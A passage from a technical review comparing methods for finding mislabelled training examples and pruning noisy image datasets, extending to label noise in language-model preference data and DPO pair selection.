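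The result on chest X-rays was much weaker. Jørgensen and colleagues took a dataset for detecting fluid around the lungs and changed a fifth of the positive labels to negative. Their network, a ResNet-18, was too large for the full calculation, so they computed the Hessian for its last layer only. Changed labels had higher influence scores on average, but many correct labels also scored high. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had changed labels, whereas for a misclassified MNIST digit all ten did. Three is more than expected by chance, but a single test image is weak evidence.

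Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, ran a larger comparison on the human labels of CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. They found that most influence estimates became nearly useless once the network had fitted the noisy training set, and that detection closely followed the network's accuracy on clean validation images. Their remedy starts with the trained network and tunes it for 1,000 steps on 10,000 correctly labelled images, looking for a *flat* minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. They then score each training example z by

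∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where H is now the Hessian on the validation images.

The table gives the AUROC, then the average precision. GEX also tunes the network on the clean images 32 separate times, whereas LiSSA and TracIn use networks trained only on the noisy labels.

| Estimator | CIFAR-10N, majority vote | CIFAR-10N, "worst" | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA | 0.60 / 0.33 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.57 / 0.51 |
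| TracIn | 0.54 / 0.29 | 0.66 / 0.63 | 0.56 / 0.52 |
| GEX | 0.87 / 0.78 | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.90 / 0.89 |
| Flat minimum | 0.96 / 0.80 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.91 / 0.85 |

On CIFAR-100N, GEX has the higher average precision, but the flat-minimum score has the higher AUROC. The flat-minimum score has the same AUROC on both versions of CIFAR-10N but a much lower average precision on the majority-vote labels, because those labels contain fewer errors.

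Influence probably doesn't explain these gains. Both of the good methods tuned the network on clean images, and the poor ones did not. The new score is also always positive, so it can't separate harmful examples from helpful ones. Apart from the choice of Hessian, its formula is that of self-influence, which for the last layer reduces to the squared error norm times the squared feature length. The score mostly measures how badly a training label fits a network that has learned from clean data. The natural baseline would be the tuned network's loss, which Ye and colleagues didn't report. When they replaced the new score with the standard estimate of harm on the tuned network, the AUROC on the "worst" labels was 0.42, worse than guessing.

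Ye and colleagues prove a bound on how often an estimate gets the *sign* of an influence wrong, and the bound tightens as the minimum gets flatter. But the theorem assumes that estimates for harmful examples are negative on average, so it does not apply to a score that is always positive.

None of these influence studies included loss or confidence as a baseline. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) also left them out of its MNIST experiment, which mislabelled 20% of the images at random and ranked the images by self-influence. Its new estimator found the errors only 0.05% better than TracIn, 3.8% better than influence functions and 13.9% better than TRAK, which uses compressed gradients. It is therefore an open question whether any of these methods beats sorting by loss, and the algebra for the last layer gives little reason to expect a large gap.

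### Why influence estimates are fragile

Influence estimates rely on the approximations described earlier, and they also have trouble with memorised errors. A network that has memorised a wrong label has a tiny gradient on it, so the example seems to have little influence. Using an earlier checkpoint helps. When Ye and colleagues used the best checkpoint, LiSSA's AUROC on the "worst" labels rose from 0.66 to 0.79, but they needed the true labels to identify that checkpoint. They also cite work showing that, in nonlinear networks, the usual estimates approximate something other than the effect of retraining.

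The estimates also change with randomness in training. Panda and colleagues trained a small network on part of MNIST twice, swapping only the order of two images of the digit 1. One of these images got a high influence score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later. Across random seeds, influence functions, TracIn and TRAK selected noticeably different sets of influential examples. Panda and colleagues' own estimator compares a test example's gradients with those of batches that include a given training example and batches that don't. It then uses a statistical test on the difference in similarity over many training steps. Its selections were much more consistent, but on MNIST its recall was almost the same as TracIn's.

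Measuring the harm a training example does requires validation data with reliable labels. If the validation labels contain the same systematic errors as the training labels, a mislabelled training example lowers the loss on validation examples with the same mistake and looks helpful. Self-influence needs no validation data, but it doesn't measure harm to other examples.

Ye and colleagues tested how much clean data their method needs on the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10N. With 1,000 clean images instead of 10,000, its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.94 and its average precision from 0.95 to 0.91. The margin of averaged probabilities, which uses no clean images, reached 87% precision and recall on the same labels.

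## Can a method keep hard examples and drop mislabelled ones?

When pruning noisy data, keeping the hardest examples collects wrong labels, while keeping the easiest ones leaves out most of the variety. Park and colleagues measured the second problem on the single-worker labels of CIFAR-10N. Small-loss selection chose a fifth of the images in which only 0.1% of labels were wrong, compared with about 18% in a random fifth. Yet the network trained on the random fifth reached 87.5% accuracy, while the one trained on the cleaner fifth reached only 77.6%. Both used SOP+, which corrects suspicious labels during training, so the wrong labels in the random fifth probably did less harm than usual.

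A repair therefore has to beat both random selection and small-loss selection, and ideally also beat training on all the data. Several papers leave out one of these three comparisons.

### Dropping the hardest examples and sampling the rest

Coverage-centric coreset selection (CCS) is the simplest repair. Cho and colleagues, who ran it as a baseline, used AUM as the measure of difficulty. The method has four steps:

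1. Rank the examples by difficulty.
2. Discard a fixed share of the hardest.
3. Divide the remaining range of scores into bins.
4. Draw the same number of examples from each bin.

The cut in step 2 removes likely errors, and the bins restore coverage. Most images in a standard dataset are easy and fall into a few bins, so drawing equally from all bins still makes hard images a larger share of the selection than of the full dataset.

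How many of the hardest examples to cut depends on how much data is kept. For CIFAR-10, Cho and colleagues cut none of them when they kept at least 50% of the data, the hardest 10% when they kept 20% or 30%, and the hardest 30% when they kept 10%. With clean labels, this prevents the collapse in accuracy that EL2N suffers when little data is kept. With 10% of the data, CCS reached 85.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 54.2% on CIFAR-100 and 57.3% on ImageNet, about 2, 9 and 5 percentage points more than random selection.

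Removing a fixed fraction of the hardest examples may do little against label noise if that fraction was chosen for clean labels. Suppose 10,000 of 50,000 examples are mislabelled and the score ranks all of them as hardest. Removing the hardest 10% drops only 5,000 of them. The other 5,000 fill the hardest remaining bins, and sampling equally from every bin over-represents them. On CIFAR-100 with 20% uniform noise, CCS stayed within 0.2 points of random selection at every share from 30% to 90%.

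A fault in the AUM scores may also have contributed. Cho and colleagues write that their AUM baseline discards the examples with the lowest AUM, which should remove wrong labels. But in the noisy test with half the data kept, that baseline reached 22.0%, compared with 58.1% for random selection, as if it had kept the mislabelled examples.

### Signals that change over time

A hard correct example and a mislabelled one can have the same loss at one point in training but behave differently over time. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) train a network on half of the training set, continue training on the other half alone, and record how soon the network forgets each example from the first half. It forgets mislabelled examples quickly, presumably because the second half contains many similar images with the right label. It forgets rare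 correct examples more slowly, since little in the second half contradicts them. Scoring the whole dataset requires repeating the procedure with the halves swapped.

The DUAL score multiplies an example's average difficulty by the standard deviation of its confidence, and computing it takes only part of one training run. Cho and colleagues found that early in training, confidence on mislabelled examples is low and varies little, because the network hasn't begun to fit them. Three invented examples, with a window of four epochs, show the effect.

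| Example | Confidence over four epochs | Mean | Standard deviation | DUAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct | 0.80, 0.95, 0.90, 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.076 | 0.007 |
| Hard, correct | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.222 | 0.150 |
| Mislabelled | 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The hard example gets by far the highest score, although EL2N or the loss would rank the mislabelled one as harder. But if the network later memorises the wrong label and its confidence climbs from 0.10 to 0.60, the mislabelled example gets the same score as the hard one. Cho and colleagues therefore stop scoring after 50 of 200 epochs when CIFAR-100 has label noise.

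An older score, Dyn-Unc, uses only the standard deviation and averages it over the whole run. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier with two training examples, the example closer to the boundary overtakes the farther one in score earlier under the DUAL product than under the variance alone, so DUAL can stop sooner.

The table gives their test accuracies, in percent, on CIFAR-100 with 20% uniform noise. Training on all the noisy data gave 65.3%, and training on the original labels gave 78.9%.

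| Selection | 70% kept | 50% kept | 30% kept | 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 61.8 | 58.1 | 50.1 | 32.0 |
| CCS | 61.9 | 58.2 | 50.2 | 30.7 |
| Forgetting | 64.0 | 67.5 | 59.3 | 32.1 |
| Dyn-Unc | 74.1 | 73.4 | 67.2 | 48.0 |
| DUAL | 75.4 | 73.4 | 67.6 | 43.3 |
| DUAL with sampling | 75.4 | 73.3 | 68.4 | 54.0 |

Training on the 70% of the data that DUAL selected beat training on all of it by ten points. In a plot of a DUAL selection that kept half the data, only 116 of the 10,000 mislabelled images remained, making up under 0.5% of the subset. The gain was larger with 40% noise, where keeping half the data gave 69.9% accuracy, compared with 52.7% for full training and 43.2% for random selection.

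The forgetting score also does well here, which seems odd for a method that keeps hard examples. This is probably because the network rarely learns a wrong label early in training, so it has nothing to forget. A mislabelled example then gets a low score, like an easy one, unless the implementation gives never-learned examples an infinite forgetting count, as Toneva and colleagues did.

Cho and colleagues did not include small-loss selection, the obvious competitor, in their noise tables. Qin and colleagues later compared it with DUAL under their own training recipe, which used a different optimiser and learning-rate schedule. On CIFAR-100 with 20% uniform noise and half the data kept, DUAL reached 71.3%, small-loss selection 64.9% and random selection 64.0%. Full training reached 71.4% under this recipe, so DUAL's eight-point lead over full training in the earlier table disappeared. Much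 of that lead probably came from a recipe that handled noise badly.

DUAL can do worse than random selection when noise is extreme. When Qin and colleagues made 80% of the labels wrong and kept 70% of the data, accuracy was 22.7% with DUAL, 30.3% with random selection and 13.7% with small-loss selection. A network learns slowly from such data, so its confidence on correct labels may at first stay low and flat, as it does on wrong ones.

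### Entropy with a sign for the label

Entropy by itself ignores the assigned label, so it can't separate hard correct examples from mislabelled ones, and it did worse than random selection in the noisy tests described earlier. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a signed entropy, which is positive when the model's top class matches the assigned label and negative when it doesn't, and sums it over all epochs. An example the network learns late collects negative values first and positive ones afterwards, while a mislabelled example usually stays negative.

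To choose a cutoff for a dataset of N images in K classes, they move a random sample of N/(K + 1) images to an invented extra class. They then flag every image whose total is below the sample's average, much as Pleiss and colleagues do with AUM.

The four examples from the first table of this report have signed entropies of +0.06 (A), +0.69 (B), −0.10 (C) and −0.69 (D) at that checkpoint. The score puts B and D at opposite ends, which no score based on the margin or loss does. It separates them only because the sign flips as confidence passes one half, where entropy is largest, so a small change in the model could swap them. C, the clear image with a wrong label, scores only slightly lower than A, because a model that confidently rejects a label has low entropy. The method works if the network stays uncertain about mislabelled images during training, and Li and colleagues observed this uncertainty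 on images of skin lesions and of the retina.

Li and colleagues measure how well the score detects label errors with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On the human labels of CIFAR-100N, it scored 81.4, compared with 74.5 for AUM and 79.2 for the best competing method. On skin images with label errors that copied a trained classifier's confusions, the signed version scored between 47.8 and 79.9 as the noise rate rose from 10% to 50%, while plain entropy scored between 35.3 and 63.7. The sign therefore accounts for much of the performance. They also used the score to clean data for four noise-robust training methods, and all four improved. Li and colleagues did not compare the score with random or small-loss selection when each keeps the same share of examples, so whether it saves more useful hard examples than a loss filter remains untested.

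### Distances between features

Another way to judge whether an image belongs with its label is to look at its features. The Moderate method measures how far each image's features lie from the centre of its labelled class and keeps the images closest to the median distance, because images near the centre are probably redundant and those far away may be mislabelled.

The median shifts when there are many errors. Suppose mislabelled examples always lie farther from the class centre than correctly labelled ones. With 20% noise and half the data kept, Moderate takes the examples between the 25th and 75th percentiles of distance, none of which are mislabelled. With 50% noise, the median falls where the correctly labelled and mislabelled examples meet, so half the kept examples are mislabelled regardless of how much data is kept.

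The measured results are worse than this ideal case. On CIFAR-100 with 20% uniform noise, Cho and colleagues found that Moderate's accuracy was slightly below random selection's with 70% of the data kept (61.5% against 61.8%) and with 50% kept (57.5% against 58.1%). With 50% noise and half the data kept, Qin and colleagues found it far behind, at 22.3% against 47.2%. However, when Moderate selected a fifth of CIFAR-10N, Park and colleagues found that only 6.6% of the selected labels were wrong, compared with about 18% in the full dataset. For CIFAR-100N, they report 64.6% wrong labels when Moderate keeps 80% of the data, but this must be a mistake. Only about 40% of the labels in CIFAR-100N are wrong, so even keeping all of them would make only 50% of the selected labels wrong.

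Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues (2025), in *HyperCore*, train a small network for each class instead:

1. The network for class c maps each image to a vector. Training pulls images labelled c towards the origin and pushes the others away, with equal numbers of each in a batch.
2. Each image labelled c gets a score equal to the length of its vector.
3. For every possible cutoff, the method computes the share of images labelled c inside the cutoff minus the share of other images inside it. This difference is called Youden's J.
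4. It keeps the images labelled c that fall inside the cutoff with the largest J.

For example, a cutoff that includes 90% of the images labelled "cat" and 2% of the images with other labels has a J of 0.88. A wider cutoff that includes 95% of the first group and 9% of the second has a J of 0.86, so the method selects the narrower one. Each class gets its own cutoff, and nobody has to choose in advance what share of examples to keep.

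HyperCore's geometric method is similar to confidence filtering. For an image labelled c whose vector has length a, the training loss is h(a) = √(a² + 1) − 1, which always rises with a, so ranking images by length is the same as ranking them by loss. If exp(−h(a)) stands for the probability that the image belongs to the class, h(a) is the usual cross-entropy for that probability. HyperCore is therefore small-loss selection with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class. A class network that memorises its mislabelled images will give them short vectors, just as an ordinary network gives memorised images a low loss.

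Moser and colleagues compared selection methods on CIFAR-10 with 10% uniform label noise, keeping the same share of the data for each method. HyperCore reached 89.1% accuracy with 30% kept, 92.6% with 50% and 93.7% with 90%, while GraNd reached 44.8% with 30% and 79.4% with 50%. Training on all the data reached 90.8%. HyperCore was almost as accurate as it was with clean labels. But the noisy comparison includes neither random nor small-loss selection, and on clean labels HyperCore trailed random selection at every share from 5% upwards, for instance by 71.1% to 75.7% with 10% kept. Like other filters that prefer typical images, it gives up some accuracy when there is little noise to remove.

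### Choosing examples that help correct the others

Some methods correct wrong labels during training, so a subset chosen for them may include mislabelled examples that they can correct. Prune4ReL, by Park and colleagues, is designed to select subsets for two such methods, SOP+ and DivideMix. Both combine an ordinary loss on examples the network is confident about with a consistency loss, which pushes the network to give the same prediction for distorted versions of an image. If a mislabelled image has similar, correctly labelled neighbours, the network tends to assign it their class.

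The selection works as follows:

1. Train a network briefly (10 epochs on CIFAR-10N, 30 on CIFAR-100N) and record the highest probability it gives to any class on each image. This figure ignores the assigned label.
2. Count two images as neighbours if the cosine similarity of their features is at least a threshold, 0.975 on CIFAR-10N and 0.95 on CIFAR-100N.
3. For every image in the full training set, add up the recorded probabilities of its neighbours in the subset, each weighted by similarity. Park and colleagues call the sum the neighbourhood confidence.
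4. Add images one at a time so as to raise the sum of tanh(neighbourhood confidence) over the whole dataset.

Because the tanh function flattens out, the selected subset spreads over the data. An image with a recorded probability of 0.9 and no selected neighbours adds tanh(0.9) = 0.72 to its own term. If its selected neighbours already contribute 1.5 to the sum inside the tanh, it adds only tanh(2.4) − tanh(1.5) = 0.08. An uncertain image with a probability of 0.4 in an uncovered region would add 0.38 and be selected before it.

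Park and colleagues prove that greedy selection gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. Their proof assumes that each step adds the image that most increases the total over the whole dataset. Their published algorithm considers only the increase in the candidate's own term, which is faster to compute, but the guarantee does not clearly apply to it.

The table compares subsets for SOP+. Each cell gives test accuracy and then the share of wrong labels, both in percent. For random selection, the share of wrong labels is that of the whole dataset. The last row is the plain version of Prune4ReL.

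| Selection | CIFAR-10N, 20% kept | CIFAR-100N, 20% kept | CIFAR-100N, 60% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.5 / 18 | 46.5 / 40 | 60.8 / 40 |
| Small loss | 77.6 / 0.1 | 48.5 / 3.5 | 63.9 / 16.3 |
| Smallest top-two gap | 52.1 / 29.7 | 20.0 / 61.5 | 50.4 / 51.6 |
| Forgetting | 82.4 / 17.0 | 38.0 / 37.9 | 63.2 / 33.0 |
| GraNd | 24.2 / 67.5 | 11.0 / 93.9 | 38.7 / 61.2 |
| Prune4ReL | 87.8 / 17.0 | 50.2 / 28.3 | 63.9 / 33.3 |

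Prune4ReL removes few mislabelled examples. On CIFAR-10N its subset is almost as noisy as a random one and as noisy as the one chosen by forgetting. However, SOP+ corrected 90.3% of the wrong labels in the Prune4ReL subset and only 61.7% of those in the forgetting subset. A subset's noise rate therefore does not fully predict how well a network will learn from it.

Prune4ReL's gains over simple rules are modest. A version that balances the classes reached 88.5% on CIFAR-10N and 52.9% on CIFAR-100N with a fifth of the examples kept. With 40% or more of CIFAR-100N kept, it was at most 0.3 points ahead of small-loss selection, which is within the variation between runs. On ImageNet with 20% of labels moved to the next class in the list, random selection beat small-loss selection at every share tested. With a tenth kept, random selection reached 42.5%, small-loss selection 31.4% and Prune4ReL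 44.3%. The comparisons don't include SOP+ on the full dataset, so they can't show how much pruning reduces accuracy.

Prune4ReL also depends on label correction. When Qin and colleagues kept 30% of CIFAR-10N with its "worst" labels and used ordinary training, accuracy was 59.7% with Prune4ReL subsets and 69.0% with random ones.

### Following losses during training

The methods so far choose a fixed subset before the final training run. InfoBatch and SeTa are dynamic, so they can change which images they use at every epoch. InfoBatch computes the average loss, skips a random half of the examples below it, and doubles the gradients of the rest of those examples. An easy example then appears half as often with twice the weight, so its expected effect on training stays the same. SeTa ranks examples by loss and moves a window over the ranking as training proceeds.

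AlignPrune, by Qin and colleagues, keeps these procedures but replaces the loss with another score:

1. Store each training example's loss over the last 25 epochs.
2. Store the average loss on a small, correctly labelled reference set over the same epochs.
3. Compute the Pearson correlation between the two sequences.
4. Use this correlation wherever InfoBatch or SeTa would use the loss, so that low correlations mark an example for pruning.

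Three invented loss sequences show why a correlation can help where the loss fails.

| Images | Loss over four epochs | Correlation with reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference set | 2.0, 1.6, 1.3, 1.1 | |
| Hard, correct | 4.5, 4.1, 3.8, 3.7 | about +1 |
| Mislabelled | 2.5, 2.9, 3.3, 3.6 | about −1 |

The correctly labelled example has the higher loss at every epoch, so a loss filter would drop it first. But its loss falls along with the reference loss, while the mislabelled example's loss rises as the network gets better at recognising the true class. Nagaraj and colleagues had used a similar correlation to choose fixed subsets of clean data. The signal weakens once the network starts to memorise wrong labels, because the loss on mislabelled examples then falls too.

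### Accuracy at the same share kept

Qin and colleagues ran the fixed and dynamic methods with the same training recipe and without label correction, which makes theirs the broadest comparison. The table gives test accuracy in percent. About 40% of the labels are wrong in CIFAR-100N and in the "worst" version of CIFAR-10N, and 9% are wrong in the majority-vote version of CIFAR-10N. For dynamic methods, the column headings refer to a budget of forward passes rather than a fixed set of images, because these methods may use every image at some point. The paper is not entirely clear about how many passes these methods got, so small differences between fixed and dynamic methods mean little.

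| Method | CIFAR-100N, 70% kept | CIFAR-100N, 50% kept | CIFAR-100N, 30% kept | CIFAR-10N "worst", 30% kept | CIFAR-10N majority, 30% kept | CIFAR-100 original labels, 30% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 56.1 | 56.1 | 56.1 | 78.3 | 90.7 | 78.2 |
| *Fixed subset* | | | | | | |
| Random | 53.3 | 51.8 | 45.9 | 69.0 | 86.6 | 69.7 |
| Small loss | 58.0 | 56.1 | 49.8 | 74.4 | 76.3 | 55.7 |
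| Smallest top-two gap | 48.0 | 36.3 | 10.6 | 15.1 | 71.7 | 56.7 |
| Forgetting | 57.7 | 56.4 | 50.0 | 70.9 | 86.2 | 58.6 |
| GraNd | 40.2 | 25.8 | 14.7 | 10.2 | 52.1 | 46.2 |
| Moderate | 52.1 | 49.0 | 43.3 | 66.3 | 84.8 | 60.6 |
| DUAL | 58.8 | 59.9 | 57.9 | 80.4 | 90.3 | 68.9 |
| *Dynamic* | | | | | | |
| Random each epoch | 54.7 | 54.1 | 53.3 | 75.9 | 87.4 | 75.2 |
| SeTa | 55.6 | 55.7 | 55.2 | 77.7 | 89.5 | 77.2 |
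| SeTa with AlignPrune | 56.3 | 56.3 | 55.5 | 79.4 | 90.0 | 77.8 |
| InfoBatch | 56.1 | 56.0 | 55.0 | 79.4 | 89.9 | 77.1 |
| InfoBatch with AlignPrune | 59.4 | 60.7 | 58.3 | 81.0 | 90.8 | 77.5 |

Small-loss selection is a good choice when about 40% of the labels are wrong. With 70% of CIFAR-100N kept, it beats training on the full dataset and comes within a point of DUAL. When only 9% of labels are wrong and 30% of the data is kept, it trails random selection by ten points, because it has no errors left to remove and discards correct hard examples. On the original labels, it trails by fourteen points.

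DUAL is the strongest fixed rule on all the human-labelled sets. With 30% of CIFAR-100N kept, it reaches 57.9%, twelve points above a random subset and almost level with InfoBatch plus AlignPrune at 58.3%. It needs no clean reference images, so it is a simpler way to get most of what AlignPrune achieves there. But on the original labels, DUAL is slightly worse than random selection and at least six points behind every dynamic method.

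The dynamic methods also do clearly better when noise is extreme. With 80% uniform noise on CIFAR-100 and a 30% budget, drawing a fresh random subset each epoch gave 41.0% accuracy, full training 39.8% and DUAL 19.9%. The exception is SeTa, which reached only 30.4% on CIFAR-10 with the same noise and budget, compared with 65.6% for full training and 60.2% for fresh random subsets. AlignPrune raised SeTa to 58.0%, still below fresh random subsets. SeTa's training also failed on WebVision and Clothing-1M, so Qin and colleagues report no results for it there.

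Part of the advantage over full training may come from a smaller budget, which leaves the network less time to memorise wrong labels. With 50% uniform noise on CIFAR-100, full training reached 58.6% accuracy, fresh random subsets with a 30% budget reached 62.7%, and InfoBatch with AlignPrune reached 64.7%. Random selection therefore achieved about two-thirds of the 6.1-point gain over full training.

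### Does AlignPrune remove the influence of wrong labels?

Qin and colleagues argue that loss-based dynamic pruning breaks down under noise because it keeps the examples with high losses, but their results for InfoBatch don't show a breakdown. Averaged over the six kinds of noise on CIFAR-100, InfoBatch beat full training by 0.6, 0.9 and 1.8 points as the budget shrank from 70% to 30%. One would expect it to hold up because of its weighting. It skips only easy examples, but it doubles the weight of the easy ones it keeps, so its average gradient is the same as the gradient on the full, noisy dataset.

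AlignPrune inherits the weighting, which Qin and colleagues present as an advantage because it keeps the gradient unbiased. An example with a low correlation appears in half the epochs with double weight, so a wrong label has the same expected influence as in full training. A method that truly preserves the full-data gradient can't remove that influence, so it is unclear why AlignPrune beats full training by up to 7.4 points.

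Occasional, heavily weighted updates may make errors harder to memorise, or the gains may come from cases where the weighting doesn't hold exactly. Raising the pruning probability from 0.5 towards 1.0, at which all low-scoring examples are removed, improved accuracy under every type of noise but lowered it on clean labels. This fits the view that removal matters more than reweighting.

The improvement also varies in size. The largest gain over InfoBatch is 6.3 points, on CIFAR-100 with 50% uniform noise and a 70% budget. With the same noise, the gains at the two smaller budgets are 1.5 and 1.1 points. Across all 18 noisy settings on CIFAR-100, the median gain is about one point, and the average gain over SeTa is 0.7 points. The gains on human labels are among the larger ones, at 3.3 to 4.7 points over InfoBatch.

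Those larger gains don't reappear in the paper's follow-up tests. On CIFAR-100N with human labels, AlignPrune reaches 56% to 57% accuracy in the experiments that vary the window length and the reference set, while the InfoBatch version reaches 58.3% to 60.7% in the main results. The follow-up tests may have used the SeTa version, which has similar results, but the paper doesn't name the base method. If they used the InfoBatch version, its lead over plain InfoBatch is under one point.

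### Clean references, tuned settings and artificial noise

AlignPrune's reference set can be small and need not be perfectly clean. Qin and colleagues normally used 10,000 correctly labelled images for CIFAR, but ten were enough in most settings, and twenty were enough with 80% noise. A reference set chosen from the noisy data by small-loss selection did about as well as a clean one (56.0% to 56.8% on CIFAR-100N). The reference set does need to be cleaner than the training set. On CIFAR-100N, where 40% of the training labels are wrong, accuracy stayed above 56% with up to 30% wrong labels in the reference set but fell to 53.7% with 40%.

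They also tested whether the clean images alone explained the improvement, by using them to set InfoBatch's loss threshold. InfoBatch hardly improved. A stricter test would add the same images to the competing methods' training data, but ten reference images would make little difference.

Other methods depend on settings that researchers chose for a known noise rate or a particular dataset. For CIFAR-100, Cho and colleagues lengthened DUAL's scoring period from 30 to 50 epochs when labels were noisy. They also raised the parameter that controls how quickly sampling shifts towards easy examples, from 4 on clean data to 6 at 20% and 30% noise and 8 at 40%. A practitioner would have to estimate the noise rate before choosing these values. Prune4ReL's neighbour threshold ranges from 0.975 on CIFAR-10N down to 0.8 on Clothing-1M. HyperCore avoids such choices, but it has to train 1,000 networks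 for ImageNet.

Most of the tests use artificial noise, and papers don't always describe it reliably. Qin and colleagues almost certainly used uniform noise, although they write that their symmetric noise moves labels to the next class. If 80% of CIFAR-10 labels had moved to the next class, a network would have learned the wrong class for most images, and full training could not have reached 65.6% accuracy.

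The differences are smaller on large datasets with natural errors. AlignPrune improved InfoBatch by an average of 0.5 points on WebVision and Clothing-1M. On ImageNet with 20% artificial errors, AlignPrune beat full training by an average of 0.6 points over six networks, while InfoBatch was 0.7 points worse than full training. The only test on text used a small network on news articles. With 50% uniform noise, AlignPrune reached 28.4%, InfoBatch 26.2% and full training 26.7%.

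Correcting labels made more difference than choosing examples. On CIFAR-100N with a 50% budget, adding SOP+ to InfoBatch raised accuracy from 56.0% to 66.8%, and adding AlignPrune on top raised it only to 67.6%. Prune4ReL with SOP+ reached 62.2% with the same budget. With 80% uniform noise, correcting labels lowered accuracy. InfoBatch with SOP+ reached 24.0% and AlignPrune with SOP+ 32.9%, both below the 39.8% from ordinary training on all the data.

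## What changes when the labels come from models or preference judgements?

In the image experiments, people or keywords supplied the labels and a separate network scored them. Language models often train on labels from another model, or on judgements about which of two answers is better. These labels contain many errors, and they usually come with a number that can stand in for the margin. Few studies directly compare selecting examples by that number with confidence filtering, so there is less evidence than for images.

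### What takes the place of the margin

*Weak-to-strong* training uses a weaker model, the teacher, to label data for a stronger one, the student, as an analogy for a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. The margin here is the teacher's confidence in its own answer. As with the pseudo-labels in FixMatch, the label is always the labeller's top choice, so no example has a negative margin under the teacher. If the teacher is calibrated, about 45% of the labels it gives with a confidence of 0.55 are wrong, but only 1% of those it gives with 0.99. Errors are therefore more common where confidence is low, but the teacher's confidence score can't be used to identify its confident mistakes.

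Preference data consists of prompts with two answers each and a label that marks the preferred one. A *reward model* gives every answer a number for quality, and the margin is the *reward gap*, the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. In the usual model, which Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952, a judge prefers answer a to answer b with probability

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

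A judge who behaves this way picks the better answer 55% of the time when the gap is 0.2 and 99% of the time when it is 4.6, the same figures as for examples B and A. The error rate is 45% at the small gap and 1% at the large one, so this is boundary-concentrated noise.

Model-written solutions to maths problems have no standard margin. Possible substitutes are the probability the model assigned to its solution and how often repeated attempts reach the same answer. Errors should be more common where these are low, since such problems are near the limit of the model's ability.

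### How much noise preference data contains

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects earlier estimates of the noise rate, which were 19–37% for crowd workers, 15–41% for language models acting as judges and 21–37% for reward models.

To measure the harm, they treated the scores of a large reward model as the truth and added errors to its judgements by flipping labels at random, following the Bradley–Terry formula, or adding Gaussian error to each reward. They then trained a small language model on the noisy pairs and counted how often its answers scored higher than those of the model it started from. At noise rates below 30%, adding ten points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At the same noise rate, the three types of error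 did about equal harm.

Filtering helped only when label errors depended on the reward gap. Gao, Alon and Metzler converted each gap to a confidence and dropped the pairs below a threshold. A threshold of 0.8, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.4, removed over half of the pairs but improved results for both kinds of gap-dependent noise at every noise rate. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and made results worse. Under random flips, filtering didn't help, and the noise rate was the same at every threshold. The filter must therefore have used only the size of the gap, because checking the labels against the true rewards would have removed every flipped pair.

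The experiment makes the filter look better than it would in practice, because the filter used the same reward model that defined the correct answers. A real filter would have to rely on a less accurate one.

### Keep the large gaps or the small ones?

Papers from 2025 give conflicting advice about which pairs to keep. Most of them train with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO uses an *implicit reward*, which compares the probability of an answer under the model in training, π, with its probability under the starting model, π_ref:

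r(y) = β × ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where β is a constant. The loss on a pair is −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This is the cross-entropy loss of a two-class problem whose signed margin is the implicit reward gap, so the pairs with the highest loss are the ones with the lowest signed gap. Keeping those pairs is hard-example selection, and dropping them is confidence filtering.

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, argue for large gaps. Random errors in the judgements move the observed preferences towards fifty-fifty, so a model that fits them learns reward differences that are too small. Pairs with large gaps rarely flip, and training on them counteracts this shrinkage. Their method, BeeS, takes one gap from an external reward model and another from a small language model after DPO on 2,000 random pairs. It converts each gap to a probability that the label is right and combines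 the two:

p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)).

Two probabilities of 0.8 combine to 0.94, while 0.8 and 0.3 combine to 0.63. BeeS keeps the pairs with the highest result.

They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs from different parts of the implicit-gap ranking. The table shows win rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4, on Reddit summaries and two chat datasets.

| Pairs kept | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogues | UltraFeedback |
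|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive implicit gaps | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Gaps near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative gaps | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| BeeS | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| All pairs | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Pairs with the most negative gaps did by far the worst on all three datasets. They resemble C, since the scoring model scores the rejected answer well above the chosen one. Pairs with the largest gaps did well on the chat data but worse than random pairs on the summaries, so a single source of gaps isn't reliable.

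Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, also drop the pairs with the lowest implicit gaps, but they attribute the benefit to difficulty. Their method, Selective DPO, has three steps:

1. Split the data into halves, train a model on each half and compute its loss on the other half. Repeat with three random splits.
2. Rank the pairs by average loss.
3. Train on the easiest pairs, in order from easy to hard.

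On UltraFeedback they kept the easiest half of the pairs. The order of the pairs made little difference, so the gain came almost entirely from leaving out the hard ones. The best share to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one, which supports their view that hard pairs exceed what a small model can learn.

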